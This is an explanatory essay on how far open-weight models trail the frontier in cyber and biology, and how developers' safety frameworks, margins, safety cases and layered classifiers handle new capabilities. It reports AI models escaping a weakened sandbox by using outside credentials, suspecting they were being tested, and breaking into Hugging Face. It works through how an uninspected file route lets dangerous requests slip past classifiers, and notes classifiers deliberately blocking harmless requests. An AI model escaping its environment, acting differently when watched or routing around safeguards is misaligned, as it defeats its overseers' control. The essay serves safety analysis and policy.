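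AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on individual tasks. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

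| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months (6 on the stricter comparison) |
| The Decoder, on a study by Lyptus Research | Length of cybersecurity tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The figures are fairly close, given that they come from different tests, but they don't clearly show whether the gap is still closing. The October estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, puts a newer model, GLM-5.3, slightly further behind than AISI's range for GLM-5.2 would suggest.

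AISI calls this delay preparation time for defenders. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open equivalent between August and November. AISI warns that the estimate can't be used to predict this date, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and open models may take longer to match it. But open models already have part of this ability. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because a fix shows where the flaw is, but it gives software companies less time to get a fix to users after publishing it.

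Open models are also cheap to run. AISI put the cost of one long attempt at its simulated network at about $85 for the closed model Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. The open models' built-in safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, so AISI repeated the request.

Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. A critic quoted in the article replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its methods in a week.

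A few months may be enough to repair a browser, but biological defences such as vaccines usually take much longer. The delay before open models catch up may also be shorter in biology. Kimi K3, an open model whose weights were due at the end of July 2026, did slightly better on SecureBio's molecular biology test than GPT-5.5 did before its release in April. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that restricting GPT-5.5 would have kept that level of molecular biology knowledge from the public for only about three months.

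## How should a developer decide whether a new capability can be added?

A developer that runs its own model can decide whether to connect a search tool, allow longer unsupervised work or train the model further, and can reverse the decision if something goes wrong. The published rules for such decisions mainly cover new models and deal less fully with changes to models already in use.

### What the current rules require

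The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, has the clearest rule. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. A signatory must update its risk assessment when a model's abilities change materially. The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools and more computing at run time, but the company decides which changes are material. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change.

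OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires the company to reassess an existing model if a change in how it is offered means that earlier reports no longer apply. Letting customers fine-tune the model is one example. One report covers the model's capabilities and another covers its safeguards, and The Decoder explains that OpenAI uses both to decide whether to approve a model. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, but Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident.

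Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. Neither condition mentions a new tool for an existing model. If such a tool weakened a safeguard described in the last Risk Report, Anthropic would have to disclose the change, but it could generally wait until the next report.

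An earlier version, from October 2024, required comprehensive testing after six months of accumulated post-training improvements or a fourfold increase in effective computing (a measure that combines computing power with better methods). That rule counted small additions together, and the current policy has no equivalent.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for regular tests of the company's strongest models and extra tests when a model seems to have improved exceptionally.

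| Framework | Thresholds | What prompts a new assessment | Allowance for later improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Set for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research | Three to six months passing, or a much more capable model | Informal estimates since 2024, with no fixed margin |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels in each field | A new leading model, or a significant change in how OpenAI offers an old one | Treats test results as a minimum, with no fixed margin |
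| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" in each field | Regular tests, or an exceptional improvement | An alert level that should trigger before a model reaches the threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk levels that each company defines | Any material change, including new tools and further training | A safety margin, whose size the company chooses |

### CB-1, CB-2, High and Critical

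Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches one of them, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

CB-2 concerns new weapons and better-equipped groups. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model reaches CB-2 if it would let such a team design and deploy a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

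OpenAI calls a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, and Critical if it could create entirely new ones. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, which is close to CB-1. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and also requires them during development for a Critical model.

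Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. In its *System Card* for them (September 2026), Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed it.

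The expert trial he quotes shows why this is hard to work out. Graders estimated that experts using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to produce their reports without it, compared with 8.4 days for experts using its predecessor, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The definition of CB-2 doesn't specify how much either result should count.

OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, is at the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that level after a few days of internal tests. It confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. A year earlier, OpenAI had acted on similar uncertainty in biology with ChatGPT agent.

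### How large should the safety margin be?

If a developer lets a model come right up to a threshold, any later improvement may take it across. The safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed is meant to prevent this. The developer restricts a model as soon as it expects later additions to make the model dangerous. Put simply, the developer should check that

measured ability + expected later improvement < threshold

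METR's example testing protocol included such a margin to cover improvements that the developer might make before the next round of tests, or that malicious outsiders might make, especially if they steal the weights. The margin has to cover the developer's improvements only until the next test, but if the weights are stolen or published, it has to cover everything that anyone might add later.

Nobody knows how to estimate that improvement well. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a buffer of six times the effective computing. An addition that helped as much as five times the training computing would fit inside that buffer. Two such additions would help as much as 25 times the computing if their gains multiplied, far more than the buffer allows, but the second might add almost nothing if both helped in the same way. Given the size of the gains in the survey by Davidson and colleagues,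 even one addition could exceed the buffer.

Anthropic (2026) still publishes its review of how well it followed that policy in the first year. In the review, the company admits that its evaluations in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques couldn't give confident predictions. It had used observations and rough predictions instead. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed number with a requirement for informal estimates. This is more honest than a precise figure nobody can justify, but it leaves outsiders with nothing definite to check.

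Eli and Joel tried to forecast these gains as part of risk assessment work for SaferAI, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced models. They extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues to estimate how quickly additions improve over time. They said the work involved a lot of guesswork and that their estimates were very rough. They concluded that the existing data was insufficient and recommended experiments on how well different additions combine. They also wanted researchers to measure the effect on dangerous abilities directly, because an average over ordinary tasks may hide it.

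METR's experiments with GPT-4 show how easily a developer could set the margin too low. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's own simple one with the same model, so a tester who had tried only those two might have concluded that scaffolds add very little. METR also warned that developers had probably put less effort into improving models' performance on dangerous tasks than on ordinary ones, which could leave more room for easy improvement on the dangerous tasks.

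A developer that tests more often doesn't have to predict as far ahead. But Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and it lengthened the interval to six months. When a developer plans the addition itself, it can avoid much of the guesswork by testing the model with the new tool before anyone else gets it. The margin then has to cover only what the developer can't test, such as scaffolds that customers will build next year.

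A developer can also build a safety margin into its safeguards by blocking some harmless requests along with dangerous ones. Because Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity than earlier models, Anthropic set its classifiers to block a wider range of requests, including some harmless ones. Two months later, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic claims the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, better classifiers let it block fewer harmless requests without weakening protection.

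### Unable, or able but safeguarded

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In what is usually called an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't cause a particular harm, even when testers try hard to bring out its abilities. Alternatively, the developer can accept that the model could cause the harm and argue that the safeguards around it are sufficient.

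An inability case remains valid even if every safeguard fails, but it covers only the model and tools that the testers examined. Suppose a model fails a biology task because it lacks a few rare facts, and the developer then connects a search engine that can find them. The weights haven't changed, but the old test results no longer show that the system is safe. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had the same weakness when the prompt included the missing information.

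More autonomy can also undermine a safety case, because a capable agent may obtain access that nobody gave it, as in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened isolated environment, where the model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of the scenarios. That is far below the 39% for Mythos 5, but still more than 50 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, which weakens any safety case that relies on its behaviour in tests.

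A case that depends on safeguards needs much more evidence. At CB-1, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the model's weights. The developer would have to show that attackers can't easily get around its safeguards and keep doing so. At CB-2, the argument also has to cover well-funded groups with skilled staff.

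Results from skilled attackers are some of the best evidence for such a case. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with its bug bounties for biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic counted the result as meeting its goal of matching or exceeding what all the bounty participants could find together. An automated attacker can repeat its tests whenever the developer adds a tool, while repeating them with hundreds of people would be slow and expensive. The developer also has to show that the safeguards are running for every group of users. Anthropic's contractors went 11 months without classifiers, which would have invalidated a case that assumed the safeguards were running for everyone.

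Some additions, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, can change its safeguards. If a model is dangerous but reliably refuses harmful requests, Bowen and colleagues advise its developer to build highly reliable safeguards before allowing fine-tuning.

One model may need different arguments for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that anyone can use Fable because it has stricter safeguards, so the argument for Fable depends mainly on classifiers. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos, so the argument for it depends more on vetting.

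In practice, developers combine the two kinds of argument. In the section on misaligned models in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe. One limitation it lists is that abilities might change suddenly with scale. If the claim about limited abilities becomes doubtful, the argument depends more on the safeguards, and a developer would need to have tested them for that purpose beforehand.

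### Three safeguards and a new tool

An invented example shows how an added tool can weaken a set of safeguards without changing any of them. Suppose a request classifier misses 10% of dangerous requests, an answer classifier misses 20%, and a probe inside the model misses 50%. All these numbers are illustrative. A request gets through only if all three miss it. If they fail independently, the share that gets through is

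0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01

or 1%. If they tend to fail on the same requests, the share is higher. At worst, every request that the request classifier misses also gets past the other two, and 10% get through. Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between these figures, because a disguise that hides a request's meaning from one classifier may also hide it from another.

The developer now adds a tool that lets the model read uploaded files, but the request classifier doesn't inspect files. Requests hidden in a file have to get past only the answer classifier and the probe:

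0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

| Where the dangerous request is | Gets through if safeguards fail independently | Gets through if they fail on the same requests |
|---|---|---|
| In the chat | 1% | Up to 10% |
| In an uploaded file | 10% | Up to 20% |

If failures are independent, dangerous knowledge is ten times as likely to leak through the file route. Every safeguard would still pass the developer's old tests, because none has become worse at its original job.

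The effect on the whole service depends on which route people use. If one in five dangerous requests came in a file, the overall share getting through would be

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

But that average would be misleading, because attackers look for the weaker route, tell each other about it, and can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, an attacker in the chat needs about 230 attempts for a 90% chance of getting through at least once, while an attacker using a file needs only 22. Banning accounts after a few dozen suspicious attempts would therefore stop most attackers in the chat but far fewer of those using a file.

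The developer should therefore attack the complete system through the new route before release and measure how much gets past all the safeguards together. If too much does, the developer can keep the tool switched off until the request classifier can read files, or give the tool only to vetted users.

### Can a developer judge itself?

Each developer sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them, which is the obvious objection to all these frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some directors, must also approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

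A recent dispute over a different threshold shows how much judgement can be involved. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve. In July 2026 the company revised the definition to exclude cases where AI does much of the work but overall progress doesn't speed up. On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

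Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the assessment covered a single model, while the company told investors about where its research was heading. But a threshold that allows both conclusions in the same week gives outsiders little idea of when stronger safeguards will become mandatory.

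Critics also object that developers have loosened their commitments. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company now says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

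For its most capable models, Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when every competitor with such a model has shown strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match. It may still choose to delay at other times.

OpenAI has faced similar criticism. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, describes the new version as better organised but objects that most of its sections on safeguards don't specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. It argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment without such a standard.

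Anthropic replies that a company that pauses while others continue may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This argument has some force against a general pause, but it is much weaker against delaying a single tool, which a company can often do for a few weeks without losing its place in the industry. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent.

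Outside evaluation better addresses the problem of developers judging themselves. AISI, METR and a company called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR's disagreement about the research threshold shows that an outside reviewer with access to private data can publicly contradict the company it is reviewing. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had redacted a lot from METR's related report on the speed of Anthropic's research, and that this made the work harder for others to check.

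Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report both has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one at any time. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. About once a year, another outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

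Critics and developers agree more than one might expect about the long-term solution. Anthropic's own policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, and for evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators. If they could examine a planned addition before customers received it, they might catch a problem like the uninspected files, which a review every few months could easily miss.
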